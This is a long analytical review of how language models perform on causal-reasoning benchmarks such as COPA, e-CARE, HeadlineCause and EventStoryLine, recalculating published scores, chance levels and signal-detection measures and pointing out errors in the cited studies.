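The 22% failure rate is striking because the researchers had trained the model on every pair in both orders. The cause came first as often as it came second, so the model could gain nothing by favouring one position. When it failed, it may have mistaken the effect for the cause or, on a borderline pair, found a causal link in one order and none in the other. It was right in both orders on at most 78% of these pairs, and on fewer if any of its consistent answers were wrong.

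Han and Wang found a similar weakness on COPA, where fine-tuned models made little use of whether a question asked for a cause or an effect. In HeadlineCause, the direction of causation is part of the answer, so training does reward a model for getting it right. XLM-RoBERTa evidently learned to identify the direction for most pairs, but not reliably.

It also failed on 9.5% of English pairs that combined an explicit refutation with a different location. A denial from one city does not refute a report from another, so these errors suggest that the model sometimes relied on the form of a headline rather than its subject.

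### Newer tests on news events

HeadlineCause has attracted little attention since. The most recent language-model result appears to be from 2023, when Chan and colleagues tested ChatGPT. Its best score was 72.7%, below the 77.7% it would have got by always answering "no". The leading models of 2026 might do much better, but there seem to be no published scores for them.

*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent equivalent, a competition with 2,831 questions about news from 2016 to 2025. Each question has an event, four possible causes and a set of articles averaging about 28,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). More than one answer may be right, and some questions include the option that none of the other answers is right. A model gets full credit for choosing all the right answers and no wrong ones, half credit for choosing only some of the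 right ones, and no credit if it chooses any wrong answer.

In the competition, only *direct* causes count, which is a different standard from HeadlineCause's. If a region floods, heavy rain counts as a cause but global warming does not, even if the flood would not have happened without the warming. People also found this standard hard to apply. Three annotators judged whether each link was absent, moderate or strong, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.51.

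The winning system, which Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) describe in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, scored 0.95 out of 1. They also tested 15 models on the development questions without solved examples. Qwen3-32B scored lowest at 0.61, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning scored highest at 0.83, though stronger models have since appeared.

On the final test, which had fewer questions with several right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.904 as part of the system. Rules that corrected inconsistent answers raised this to 0.952. One rule stops the system from choosing "none" together with another option, and others compare its answers to related questions. These rules contain no knowledge about causes, so the 0.048 gain is better evidence of engineering than of causal understanding.

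The models' most common mistake was to name too few causes. On 42 development questions, none of the 14 models in the error analysis found the exact set of right answers. They chose 1.2 options on average, while the answer key had 2.4. They often named one step in a chain of events and left out the rest, or chose the most recent cause over an earlier condition that had made the event possible. Agreement between annotators was low (alpha = 0.51), so people might also disagree about which causes were direct in some of these cases.

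## ChatGPT against fine-tuned RoBERTa on the three tests

In April 2023, Chan and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions from COPA, e-CARE and HeadlineCause and compared its scores with those of fine-tuned RoBERTa. ChatGPT scored higher on COPA and e-CARE, although the researchers had not fine-tuned it on either. It scored slightly lower on HeadlineCause.

The ChatGPT results come from gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. A later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, reportedly performed similarly. Both are now long out of date. ChatGPT was tested on COPA's 500 test questions, e-CARE's 2,132 development questions and the 542 English test pairs from the three-class version of HeadlineCause.

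The researchers set the model's *temperature* to 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the one it rates most probable. At 0 it always picks the most probable word, and at 1 it picks each word as often as its probability suggests. With only two possible answers, temperature T changes the odds between them as follows:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

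Suppose ChatGPT assigns one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds from 1.5 to about 1.8, so ChatGPT still gives the less probable answer 36% of the time. If 20 of COPA's questions had this same 60/40 split, its score would typically vary by about two questions from one run to the next.

### Three prompts for the same question

The researchers wrote three prompts for each test. In one COPA question, a cashier opens the cash register, and the possible causes are that the customer searched his wallet or handed her money.

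The plain zero-shot prompt is an unfinished statement, "The cause of The cashier opened the cash register is:", followed by the two numbered alternatives. The engineered prompt uses the question "which choice is more likely to be the cause of this event?" Both include an instruction to reply only with a number. The in-context prompt adds two solved examples before the engineered question. In one, a shirt shrank because the narrator put it in the dryer. In the other, it got dark outside and the moon became visible. ChatGPT correctly chose the alternative about money with all three prompts.

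The solved examples leave out the wrong alternatives, so they show what a cause or an effect looks like but not how to choose between two candidates. One e-CARE example is also rather odd. The cause is light rain, and the effect is that the roots of many plants "are not moistened by rain". The roots would have been just as dry with no rain, so the example makes sense only if the alternative to light rain is heavy rain.

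The engineered prompt for COPA and e-CARE differs from the plain one mainly in the words "more likely", which make it clear that the model only has to compare the two alternatives. This could help when neither is an obvious effect. In one e-CARE question, people walk along a stream, and the possible effects are that they find lots of fish in it or that they go to ponds. ChatGPT wrongly chose the ponds with the plain prompt but chose the fish with the other two prompts.

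For HeadlineCause, the possible answers were that headlines A and B had no causal link, that A caused B, or that B caused A. The plain prompt was "Is there any causal relationship between these two titles?" The engineered prompt was "Will one news cause the other one?", with the options written out in full, such as "The happening of news A will cause news B."

For the human labellers, a cause only had to be necessary for its effect, but "will cause" suggests that the first event is enough to bring about the second. Oklahoma's purchase of a malaria drug was not enough, so a careful reader could answer "no" to the engineered prompt and be marked wrong. None of the three prompts explains the labellers' standard.

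### The scores and the researchers' conclusion

The table gives the accuracies Chan and colleagues report, including those for random guessing and for the best fine-tuned model on each test.

| Test | Random guessing | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned model | ChatGPT, plain prompt | ChatGPT, engineered prompt | ChatGPT, solved examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COPA | 50.0% | 90.6% | 100.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
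| e-CARE | 50.0% | 70.7% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| HeadlineCause | 20.0% | 73.5% | 83.5% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 36.2% |

They conclude that ChatGPT is strong at detecting causal relations and reasoning about them, especially on COPA. They call its results on the other two tests satisfactory and describe its HeadlineCause score as comparable to RoBERTa's. They acknowledge that solved examples made it perform much worse on HeadlineCause and that the best prompt depends on the test.

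They are less cautious in their abstract, where they credit ChatGPT with "exceptional proficiency in detecting and reasoning about causal relations". But HeadlineCause is the only one of the three tests that requires a model to detect whether a causal link exists, and ChatGPT did worst on it. The COPA and e-CARE results support a narrower conclusion, that ChatGPT is good at picking the better of two candidate causes or effects.

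Other results in the study also cast doubt on the broader claim. On MATRES, a test of which of two events in a text began first, ChatGPT scored at most 47.9%, against 84.0% for the best fine-tuned model. On TDDMan, a similar test with events further apart, it did worse than random guessing. ChatGPT tended to answer that the event mentioned first had happened first. A cause cannot come after its effect, so a model that often gets the order of events wrong should also have trouble with the direction of causation. It could still do well on COPA, since Han and Wang's experiments showed that a model can score over 80% there while making almost no use of direction.

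### Which differences are larger than chance

On COPA, the engineered prompt gained 2 questions out of 500 over the plain prompt. On e-CARE, it gained about 102 out of 2,132. To judge whether such a gain could be luck, only the questions that exactly one of the two methods got right are informative. If b is the number that only the first method got right and c the number that only the second got right, then:

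z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If two methods are equally good, z will be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. The published accuracies give b − c but not b + c. However, b + c can't be smaller than the difference between the two scores, or larger than the total number of errors by both methods. These limits determine the smallest and largest possible z.

| Comparison | Gain in questions | Smallest z | Largest z |
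|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COPA: plain prompt over RoBERTa | 21 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| COPA: engineered over plain | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| COPA: solved examples over engineered | 9 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| e-CARE: engineered over plain | 102 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| e-CARE: engineered over solved examples | 21 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| HeadlineCause: engineered over plain | 7 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

ChatGPT's lead over RoBERTa on COPA is therefore too large to be easily explained by luck in the choice of questions, even if the two models never missed the same question. The same is true of the engineered prompt's gain on e-CARE. The two-question gain on COPA could easily be due to chance, even if every changed answer was an improvement. The remaining three differences may or may not be due to chance.

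These calculations don't cover every source of random variation. The scores of fine-tuned models vary by a point or more between training runs, and ChatGPT's answers vary because of the temperature setting.

The gain on e-CARE may also depend partly on how the researchers developed the prompt. They wrote the engineered prompts by hand to outperform a standard one, and they don't mention trying out wordings on a separate set of questions. If they compared wordings on the same 2,132 questions, the winning prompt may work better on those questions than on new ones.

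### A small RoBERTa on e-CARE

ChatGPT and RoBERTa answered different e-CARE questions. Chan and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the development questions because the answers to the test questions are private. They took their RoBERTa score from Du and colleagues, who used the test questions.

This probably made little difference. When Du and colleagues gave three models the alternatives without the premises, they scored 0.9 to 2.0 points higher on the development questions than the test questions. With the premises included, BERT's scores on the two sets were within a point of each other. ChatGPT's lead over RoBERTa was much larger, at 8.9 points with the engineered prompt and a standard error of about 1.1 points.

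A bigger problem is that ChatGPT was almost certainly compared with a larger RoBERTa on COPA than on e-CARE. Du and colleagues fine-tuned only base-sized models for e-CARE, whereas the COPA score of 90.6% is close to the 90.3% that Li and colleagues got from the large RoBERTa and well above the 80.5% they got from the base size. The base-sized RoBERTa was also at a disadvantage on e-CARE, because the dataset's filtering had targeted its weaknesses.

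BERT, a model of the same size, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 75.4%. ChatGPT did no better with the plain prompt, scoring 74.8%. With the engineered prompt, it was 4.2 points ahead of BERT, nearly four standard errors, so it still beat every fine-tuned model that Du and colleagues tested. These results don't show whether it would also have beaten a large RoBERTa.

The "best fine-tuned" score of 74.6% is ALBERT's, and BERT's was slightly higher. The mistake is understandable because the e-CARE paper is inconsistent about which model was best. The error makes ChatGPT's plain-prompt score appear to beat the best fine-tuned model by 0.2 points, when it was 0.6 points behind.

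### The wrong comparison on HeadlineCause

The HeadlineCause figures have more serious errors. The 83.5% listed as the best fine-tuned score is the result Gusev and Tikhonov report for XLM-RoBERTa on the seven-class version, which has 252 English test pairs. ChatGPT was tested on the three-class version, which has 542. On that version, XLM-RoBERTa scored 89.4%, with about 485 pairs right to ChatGPT's 394. ChatGPT's best score was therefore 16.7 points behind the fine-tuned model, not 10.8.

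The chance level of 20% is also wrong. Random guessing gives 33.3% on the version of HeadlineCause with three answers and 14.3% on the version with seven.

The origin of RoBERTa's 73.5% is unclear. Gusev and Tikhonov report no such score, so Chan and colleagues may have trained the model themselves. No whole number of right answers out of 542 rounds to 73.5%, because 398 gives 73.4% and 399 gives 73.6%. The score could be an average over several training runs or come from a different set of pairs.

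The score of 73.5% is also surprisingly low for the three-class task, where always answering "no" gets 77.7%. About three-quarters of the pairs in the whole English dataset have no causal link, so a fine-tuned model should quickly learn to favour that answer. On the seven-class task, where the most common answer is right only 27% of the time, 73.5% would be respectable. Both fine-tuned scores may come from the seven-class version. If so, the finding that ChatGPT was "comparable" to RoBERTa on HeadlineCause is based on scores from two different tasks.

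All three of ChatGPT's scores are below 77.7%, the score for answering "no" every time. Even with the engineered prompt, it got 27 fewer pairs right than constant "no" would. It may still have had some ability to recognise causal links. The 394 right answers could include all 121 causal pairs and 273 of the 421 non-causal ones, which would be an average success rate of 82% on the two kinds of pair, compared with 50% for constant "no". They could also include no causal pairs, which would make the average 47%.

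The next table compares ChatGPT's score with the engineered prompt on each test with more suitable fine-tuned scores.

| Test | ChatGPT | RoBERTa, as listed | Better comparison |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| COPA | 95.2% | 90.6% | 100.0%, best fine-tuned model |
| e-CARE | 79.6% | 70.7% | 75.4%, BERT (base size) |
| HeadlineCause | 72.7% | 73.5% | 89.4%, XLM-RoBERTa |

With the particular models in the study, ChatGPT beat fine-tuned RoBERTa on two of the three tests. But it beat the best fine-tuned score only on e-CARE, where the fine-tuned models were all small.

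### How far the HeadlineCause score collapsed

ChatGPT's accuracy on HeadlineCause fell from 72.7% to 36.2%, or from 394 right answers to 196, when the prompt included solved examples. This drop is far too large to be chance. Guessing would get about 181 pairs right (33.3%), and luck alone could account for the other 15. The new score seems to show some skill only when compared with the listed chance level of 20%, which is incorrect.

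The total of 196 correct answers also means that ChatGPT judged between 18% and 47% of the 421 non-causal pairs correctly. The share is 18% if it got all 121 causal pairs right, which leaves 75 correct answers for non-causal pairs, and 47% if it got no causal pairs right. With the engineered prompt, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 65%.

ChatGPT must therefore have reported a causal link in at least 225 pairs that had none, and perhaps in as many as 346. At best, 26% of the links it reported were real, which would be the case if it found all 121 real links and reported 346 false ones.

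The researchers' breakdown by label suggests that ChatGPT's accuracy on non-causal pairs was not near the top of the range. They found that adding solved examples to the prompt made ChatGPT better at identifying causes and effects but worse at recognising pairs with no link. In the pair they reproduce, one headline is "Guv encourages creative developers during lockdown" and the other reports that the government has hinted at extending the lockdown. With the first two prompts, ChatGPT correctly answered that there was no link. With three solved examples, it wrongly answered that the first event caused the second.

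Chan and colleagues used only one set of examples, with one pair for each possible answer. Two of the three pairs were causal, compared with 22% of the test pairs, and one of those two was the debatable pair about Indian tax officers. The third, non-causal pair matched a tennis player's remarks about a fund for lower-ranked players with the reaction on Twitter. A different set might have harmed performance less. In discussing the order of events, they warn that results can vary greatly with the choice of examples.

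*Is ChatGPT the Future of Causal Text Mining?* (Takayanagi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar collapse on a task where models judged whether passages from financial documents described a causal relation. When told it was a financial analyst, ChatGPT was 74.4% accurate without solved examples and 34.4% accurate with three. (The paper's table swaps the accuracy and F1 headings, as a comparison with its main results shows.) Always answering "no" would have been over 90% accurate, because very few passages were causal.

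Without the analyst role, however, the newer GPT-4's accuracy on the same dataset rose from 54.2% to 67.8% when the researchers added three solved examples. Solved examples therefore don't always make a model report more causes than there are.

### Whether fine-tuning still wins

More recent studies have compared prompted and fine-tuned models on other kinds of causal text. Small fine-tuned models have usually been better at deciding whether a passage describes a causal link. Prompted models have been better at finding the cause or effect in passages already known to contain one. Most of these studies used models that are now old, and none included the leading models of late 2026.

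Many of them report F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of a model's causal verdicts that are right, and *recall* is the share of the causal passages that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Takayanagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on nine datasets without giving them solved examples, and compared them with fine-tuned models, mainly DeBERTaV3. The fine-tuned models had the highest F1 on all nine. The table shows the results averaged over the datasets.

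| Model | Causal passages recognised | Non-causal passages recognised | Average of the two | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 54% | 68% | 61% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 39% | 62% | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned models | 82% | 80% | 81% | 0.79 |

GPT-4's F1 was higher than ChatGPT's, but it was hardly any better at telling the two kinds of passage apart. It mostly just answered "causal" more often, which caught more of the real cases and also produced more false alarms. (Some of ChatGPT's results seem to be listed under the wrong datasets, since they imply a different mix of causal and non-causal passages from the other models' results. The averages do not depend on the order.)

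F1 can make fine-tuned models look better than they are as well. On BECauSE, a dataset of mostly causal passages, DeBERTaV3 had an F1 of 0.90 even though it recognised only 10% of the non-causal passages. ChatGPT recognised 90% of them but had an F1 of only 0.69. The published figures imply that the test contained only about ten non-causal passages, so this result is weak evidence of which model is better.

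Kanjirangat, Antonucci and Zaffalon, in *On the Limitations of Zero-Shot Classification of Causal Relations by LLMs*, compared GPT-3.5 with fine-tuned BERT on sentences from medical abstracts. At detecting whether a sentence contained a causal relation, BERT had an F1 of 0.92. GPT-3.5 had 0.59 with a plain prompt and 0.66 when the prompt included a list of words that often signal causation.

They also ran a harder version with four labels: direct cause, tentative cause, correlation and no relation. To make the comparison fairer, they gave both models the same 500 solved examples, as training data for BERT and as part of the prompt for GPT-3.5. BERT scored 0.81 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43. But when BERT trained on only a tenth of the data, or about 300 sentences, its score dropped to 0.36, below the 0.51 that GPT-3.5 reached with the list of signal words and no solved examples.

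Some of BERT's advantage came from learning the labellers' conventions. One sentence reports that a stent, a small tube already in the patient's body, "did not interfere with surgery". The correct label was "direct causal", presumably because the sentence makes a claim about causation, even though it denies a causal link. GPT-3.5 answered that there was no relation, a sensible reading that counted as a mistake. Kanjirangat and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 almost always gave this answer when a sentence denied causation. A fine-tuned model can learn the labellers' rule from examples without a better grasp of cause and effect.

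*Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) reports how well models find causal links between events in the same sentence. It uses EventStoryLine, a collection of news stories with labelled causal links. Fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 of 52.7 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for the best fine-tuned system and 42.2 for GPT-4. GPT-4 found 95% of the real links, but only 27% of the links it reported were real. A fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, however, scored only 29.8, well below the prompted GPT models.

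Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues found the same pattern in medical text (*PubMedCausal*, 2026). They collected 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts, 13% of which contained a causal relation, and fine-tuned several models on half of them. The best was PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text, with an F1 of 0.74. The best prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 of 0.41, even with the best of the six types of prompt they tried. Labelling every passage as causal would have given an F1 of about 0.23.

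Medical vocabulary was not the main reason for the gap, because ordinary BERT scored 0.73. Fine-tuning was not enough by itself either, because the best fine-tuned chatbot-style model scored only 0.38. However, these models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not adjust the training for each one.

PubMedBERT relied heavily on causal wording. It found 84% of the test passages in which a word or phrase signalled at least one causal relation, but only 50% of those in which all the relations were implied. People also found these judgements difficult. The two annotators agreed on whether a passage was causal with a kappa of only 0.48 before a panel settled their disagreements.

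Causal wording can also mislead a model when a sentence denies causation, as in "It is falsely believed that X caused Y." *Shrome at Touché* (Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar, 2026) describes an entry in a competition that included such sentences. A simple word-count method scored an F1 of 0.79 on the development set at recognising whether a sentence was about causation, and fine-tuned BERT scored 0.87. Individual words are evidently enough for much of this task.

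It was harder to tell whether a sentence asserted or denied the causal link. The researchers had a large language model write extra training sentences that denied causation, which raised their small model's F1 on the development set from 0.77 to 0.89. It scored 0.82 on the final test. They do not report how well the large model could have done the task itself.

The comparison between prompted and fine-tuned models changes when a model has to extract a cause or an effect from a text. *ConstructCIE* (2026) found that prompted models recovered the general causes well from building-site accident reports but often failed to pick out the exact words that described them. Fine-tuned models remained competitive at picking out those words. The scoring method therefore matters, because a model can identify the right cause and still lose points for including a few extra words.

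In the 2026 FinCausal competition, systems had to answer questions about causes and effects by quoting from companies' annual reports. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, which is more forgiving about exact wording. Gautam, Hamotskyi and Hänig (2026), in *Causal Connections*, report the following scores on the 500 English questions.

| Model | Fine-tuned for the task | Score out of 5 |
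|---|---|---:|
| BERT | yes | 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 4.02 |
| BART | yes | 4.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 4.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 4.81 |

Even GPT-3.5, by then an old model, clearly beat fine-tuned BERT. The model is told in each question that there is a cause or effect to find, so a tendency to predict causal links everywhere doesn't lower its score.

Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini did best, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can matter more than size. But its lead over GPT-5.2 was only 0.05 points, and they give no margin of error. They also imply in a table caption that GPT-5.2 had 20 solved examples in its prompt, but write in the text that it had none. If it had none, adding a few might have closed the gap, since examples in the prompt substantially improved GPT-4.1 mini without any fine-tuning.

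## The same questions asked as yes or no

COPA and e-CARE don't test whether a model can recognise that two events have no causal link, and Gao and colleagues argue that this made ChatGPT look better at causal reasoning than it was. To check, they split each question into two pairs of events and asked the model whether the events in each pair were causally related. For the man who fell unconscious, the official answer was "yes" for his collapse and the blow to his head, and "no" for his collapse and the theft of his wallet.

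They tried this on four OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, all now long out of date.

| Test and model | Forced choice | Causal pairs right | Other pairs right | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COPA, text-davinci-002 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 92.4% | 74.0% |
| COPA, text-davinci-003 | 93.2% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| COPA, gpt-3.5-turbo | 96.3% | 96.3% | 43.2% | 69.7% |
| COPA, GPT-4 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 38.5% | 68.2% |
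| e-CARE, text-davinci-002 | 78.4% | 18.5% | 95.2% | 56.8% |
| e-CARE, text-davinci-003 | 76.7% | 41.0% | 86.4% | 63.7% |
| e-CARE, gpt-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 75.5% | 66.9% | 71.2% |
| e-CARE, GPT-4 | 84.5% | 84.8% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

When the questions were asked as yes or no, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 68.2% on COPA and from 84.5% to 71.2% on e-CARE. It recognised nearly all of COPA's causal pairs, but it also reported a causal link in 61.5% of the non-causal pairs. Gao and colleagues call this tendency "causal hallucination". They attribute the high forced-choice scores to a model having to judge only the easier alternative, the one whose link to the premise is more obviously present or absent. They conclude that the yes-or-no format is the more reliable test.

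(They also list yes-or-no results for fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, but these don't add up. BERT supposedly got 65.7% of e-CARE's causal pairs and 95.2% of the equally numerous other pairs right, yet only 65.0% overall.)

### Whether "no" is the right answer

COPA's answer key marks only which alternative is more plausible, so "not causal" is a doubtful label for the other one. The pair with the stolen wallet has a further problem, because the yes-or-no prompt, "is there a causal relationship between Event A and Event B?", doesn't specify which event is supposed to be the cause. The collapse may well have led to the theft. The original question excluded this reading because it was only about the cause of the collapse. A model that answers "yes" to the split version gets no credit for a reasonable answer.

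For other COPA questions, "no" is clearly right. In two examples from Roemmele and Gordon, a girl receives a trophy and the wrong cause is that she made a new friend, and a bottle is tipped and the wrong effect is that the liquid froze. But in a question reprinted in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, a drought occurs and the effect marked wrong is that the water became contaminated. This could easily happen, because a drought leaves less water to dilute pollution. In another, a girl looks pale and the effect marked wrong is that her father read her a story, a natural thing to do for a sick child.

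Li, Chen and Van Durme (2019), in *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility*, made a similar point about training. In one of their examples, a girl lands in a swimming pool, either because she jumped off the diving board or because she ran on the pool deck. Running beside a pool is a fairly good way to fall in. Yet ordinary fine-tuning pushes the score of the right alternative towards 1 and that of the wrong one towards 0, and their BERT model duly gave the two causes 0.97 and 0.03. They proposed this penalty instead:

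L = max(0, ξ − F_right + F_wrong)

Here F is the model's score for an alternative and ξ is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the better alternative is ahead by ξ, so training doesn't push the model to treat the other as impossible. This fits the answer key, which only marks which alternative is better. With this training, the two scores were 0.52 and 0.48. Accuracy on COPA rose only from 73.4% to 75.4%, a gain of ten questions that could be luck.

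Two studies asked people about COPA's alternatives one at a time. In one, *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016), crowdworkers rated the alternatives from the effect questions on a five-step scale from "impossible" to "very likely". They rated most alternatives "plausible" or "likely" and almost none "impossible". In nearly every question, the right alternative got the higher rating. The ratings show that COPA's wrong alternatives are rarely absurd, but they don't show that the premise would cause them, because the workers judged only whether each alternative might be true during or soon after the premise.

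*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* came closer to the causal question. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 pairs of events from 0 to 100 for how likely the second was as a result of the first. The ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. People disagreed most about the pairs with middling ratings, for which neither "yes" nor "no" is a good label.

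The "no" labels should be more reliable on e-CARE, because annotators were not allowed to write a false alternative that was itself a likely cause or effect, but Gao and colleagues reprint a doubtful one. In their example, a teacher wants students to think spontaneously, and the other event is that various elimination processes "was adopted to achieve that". ChatGPT answered that the events were causally related, and this was marked wrong. Yet the second sentence explicitly gives the teacher's wish as the reason, and in COPA's question about pierced ears, a wish also counts as the cause of an action.

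Gao and colleagues didn't have people answer the split questions, so it is hard to say how many of GPT-4's mistakes were due to wrong labels. If people also said "yes" to 20% of COPA's non-causal pairs, GPT-4's 61.5% would still be far too high, but a perfect score would no longer be the right target.

### Better judgement or a readier "yes"

Two models can differ in how well they tell causal pairs from other pairs, or only in how much evidence they need before answering "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates these two differences. It assumes that each pair of events gives the model some amount of evidence for a causal link, and that the model answers "yes" when that evidence exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold produces more correct "yes" answers (hits) but also more incorrect ones (false alarms).

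The distance between the average evidence for causal pairs and for other pairs is called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. A model that can't tell the pairs apart has a d′ of 0, whatever its threshold. On COPA, GPT-4's hit rate of 97.9% gives a z of 2.03, and its false-alarm rate of 61.5% gives 0.29, so its d′ is 2.03 − 0.29 = 1.74.

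The same assumptions predict how often a model should choose the right alternative in a forced choice. The prediction is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the curve back into a percentage. The table compares the predictions with the actual scores.

| Model | COPA d′ | Forced choice: predicted | Actual | e-CARE d′ | Forced choice: predicted | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
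| text-davinci-002 | 1.6 | 87% | 94.4% | 0.8 | 71% | 78.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.8 | 90% | 93.2% | 0.9 | 73% | 76.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1.6 | 87% | 96.3% | 1.1 | 79% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4 | 1.7 | 89% | 98.1% | 1.2 | 81% | 84.5% |

On COPA, d′ hardly differed between models. The standard error is roughly 0.1, so the small differences could be chance. The models differed mainly in their threshold. text-davinci-003 had the highest yes-or-no accuracy because its threshold happened to be close to the ideal. With the same d′ and the best possible threshold, GPT-4 would have scored about 81% instead of 68.2%.

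On e-CARE, d′ rose from 0.8 to 1.2, so the later models were better at telling the pairs apart, as well as more likely to say "yes". GPT-4's threshold lowered its score only slightly, since the best possible threshold would have raised it from 71.2% to about 73%. Most of the drop from its forced-choice score comes from the change of format. A model that rates the right alternative above the wrong one will get a forced choice right, but it will still make a mistake in the yes-or-no format if both are on the same side of the threshold.

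These calculations assume that the strength of evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of pair, that a model uses one threshold throughout, and that the labels are right. Wrong labels make d′ too low. Percentages near 0 or 100 make it unstable. For example, if GPT-4's hit rate on COPA had been one point higher, its d′ would have been 2.0.

The predicted forced-choice scores are fairly close to the actual ones for e-CARE but too low for COPA, especially for GPT-4. Some premises may make almost any event seem causally related, which would cause false alarms in the yes-or-no format but wouldn't affect a comparison between two alternatives for the same premise. Leaving the causal direction out of the yes-or-no prompt could also have lowered d′. The rise in forced-choice scores from 93.2% to 98.1% therefore suggests that the models got better at ranking COPA's alternatives,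 even though their yes-or-no answers don't show it.

### Pairs of events in news sentences

Gao and colleagues also used three collections of text with labelled causal links between events, including the news stories of EventStoryLine. In one EventStoryLine sentence, an employer suspends a woman from her job at a food plant, and she returns with a gun, kills two women and injures a third. The model has to say whether there is a causal relationship between "suspended" and "injuring", and the correct answer is "yes".

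GPT-4 answered "yes" to 58.6% of EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs, a result that doubtful COPA labels can't explain. The next table compares GPT-4 with a fine-tuned base-sized RoBERTa and adds d′, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Causal pairs | RoBERTa F1 | GPT-4 F1 | RoBERTa d′ | GPT-4 d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EventStoryLine | about 18% | 50.8 | 42.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
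| Causal-TimeBank | about 4% | 48.2 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| MAVEN-ERE | about 17% | 62.0 | 36.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

On EventStoryLine, GPT-4 separated causal from non-causal pairs about as well as RoBERTa did. RoBERTa's F1 was higher because its threshold for calling a pair causal reflected the training data, where most pairs are not causal. GPT-4 did not have this information. The same may be true of Causal-TimeBank, although GPT-4's sample contained only about 39 causal pairs, so its d′ there is very uncertain. On MAVEN-ERE, RoBERTa was clearly better at separating the pairs, either because it recognised causal links better or because it had learned the annotators' conventions.

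RoBERTa's threshold was not ideal for accuracy either. RoBERTa got 79.8% of EventStoryLine's pairs right, slightly less than the roughly 82% that always answering "no" would get.

To find out how the OpenAI models went wrong, the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning and sorted 100 mistakes from each. The most common mistake, made in 31 of text-davinci-003's cases and 45 of GPT-4's, was to invent a condition that would connect the events. In one case, a man who had lost his job walked into his former office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. Asked whether "walked" and "fleeing" were causally related, ChatGPT gave reasoning that confused the gunman with his victims. It wrote that people flee from intimidating situations, that walking into the office was such a situation, and that the walking had therefore caused the fleeing.

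### What solved examples did

Adding a few solved examples to the prompt usually made the models say "yes" more often, even when most of the examples were non-causal. These are results on EventStoryLine:

| Model | Solved examples | "Yes" to causal pairs | "Yes" to other pairs | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | none | 80.2% | 45.6% | 59.0% | 1.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1 causal, 2 non-causal | 94.4% | 73.4% | 38.7% | 1.0 |
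| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1 causal, 4 non-causal | 92.6% | 69.0% | 41.9% | 1.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4 causal, 2 non-causal | 82.2% | 49.7% | 56.0% | 0.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | none | 74.4% | 32.3% | 68.9% | 1.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 causal, 4 non-causal | 95.9% | 72.9% | 39.3% | 1.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 causal, 2 non-causal | 92.8% | 61.8% | 47.9% | 1.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 causal, 48 non-causal | 71.7% | 23.0% | 76.2% | 1.3 |

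With one causal and four non-causal examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell by almost 30 points, but its d′ stayed the same, so it was no worse at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones. The examples had lowered its threshold for calling a pair causal, which leads to many errors when more than 80% of the pairs are non-causal. The steady d′ also supports the assumptions behind the calculation, since a model's d′ should not depend on its threshold.

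A similar shift toward "yes" helped text-davinci-003 on e-CARE, where half the pairs are causal and the model had answered "yes" too rarely. Giving it one causal and four non-causal examples raised its hit rate from 41.0% to 83.4% and its accuracy from 63.7% to 69.5%.

Gao and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that asking for written reasoning also makes over-attribution worse. With four causal and two non-causal examples that included reasoning, text-davinci-003 got 97.1% of EventStoryLine's causal pairs and 41.1% of its non-causal pairs right. With the same numbers of examples but no reasoning, it got 92.8% and 38.2%. The examples made over-attribution worse, while the reasoning, if anything, helped slightly. On e-CARE, however, the prompt with reasoning produced more "yes" answers.

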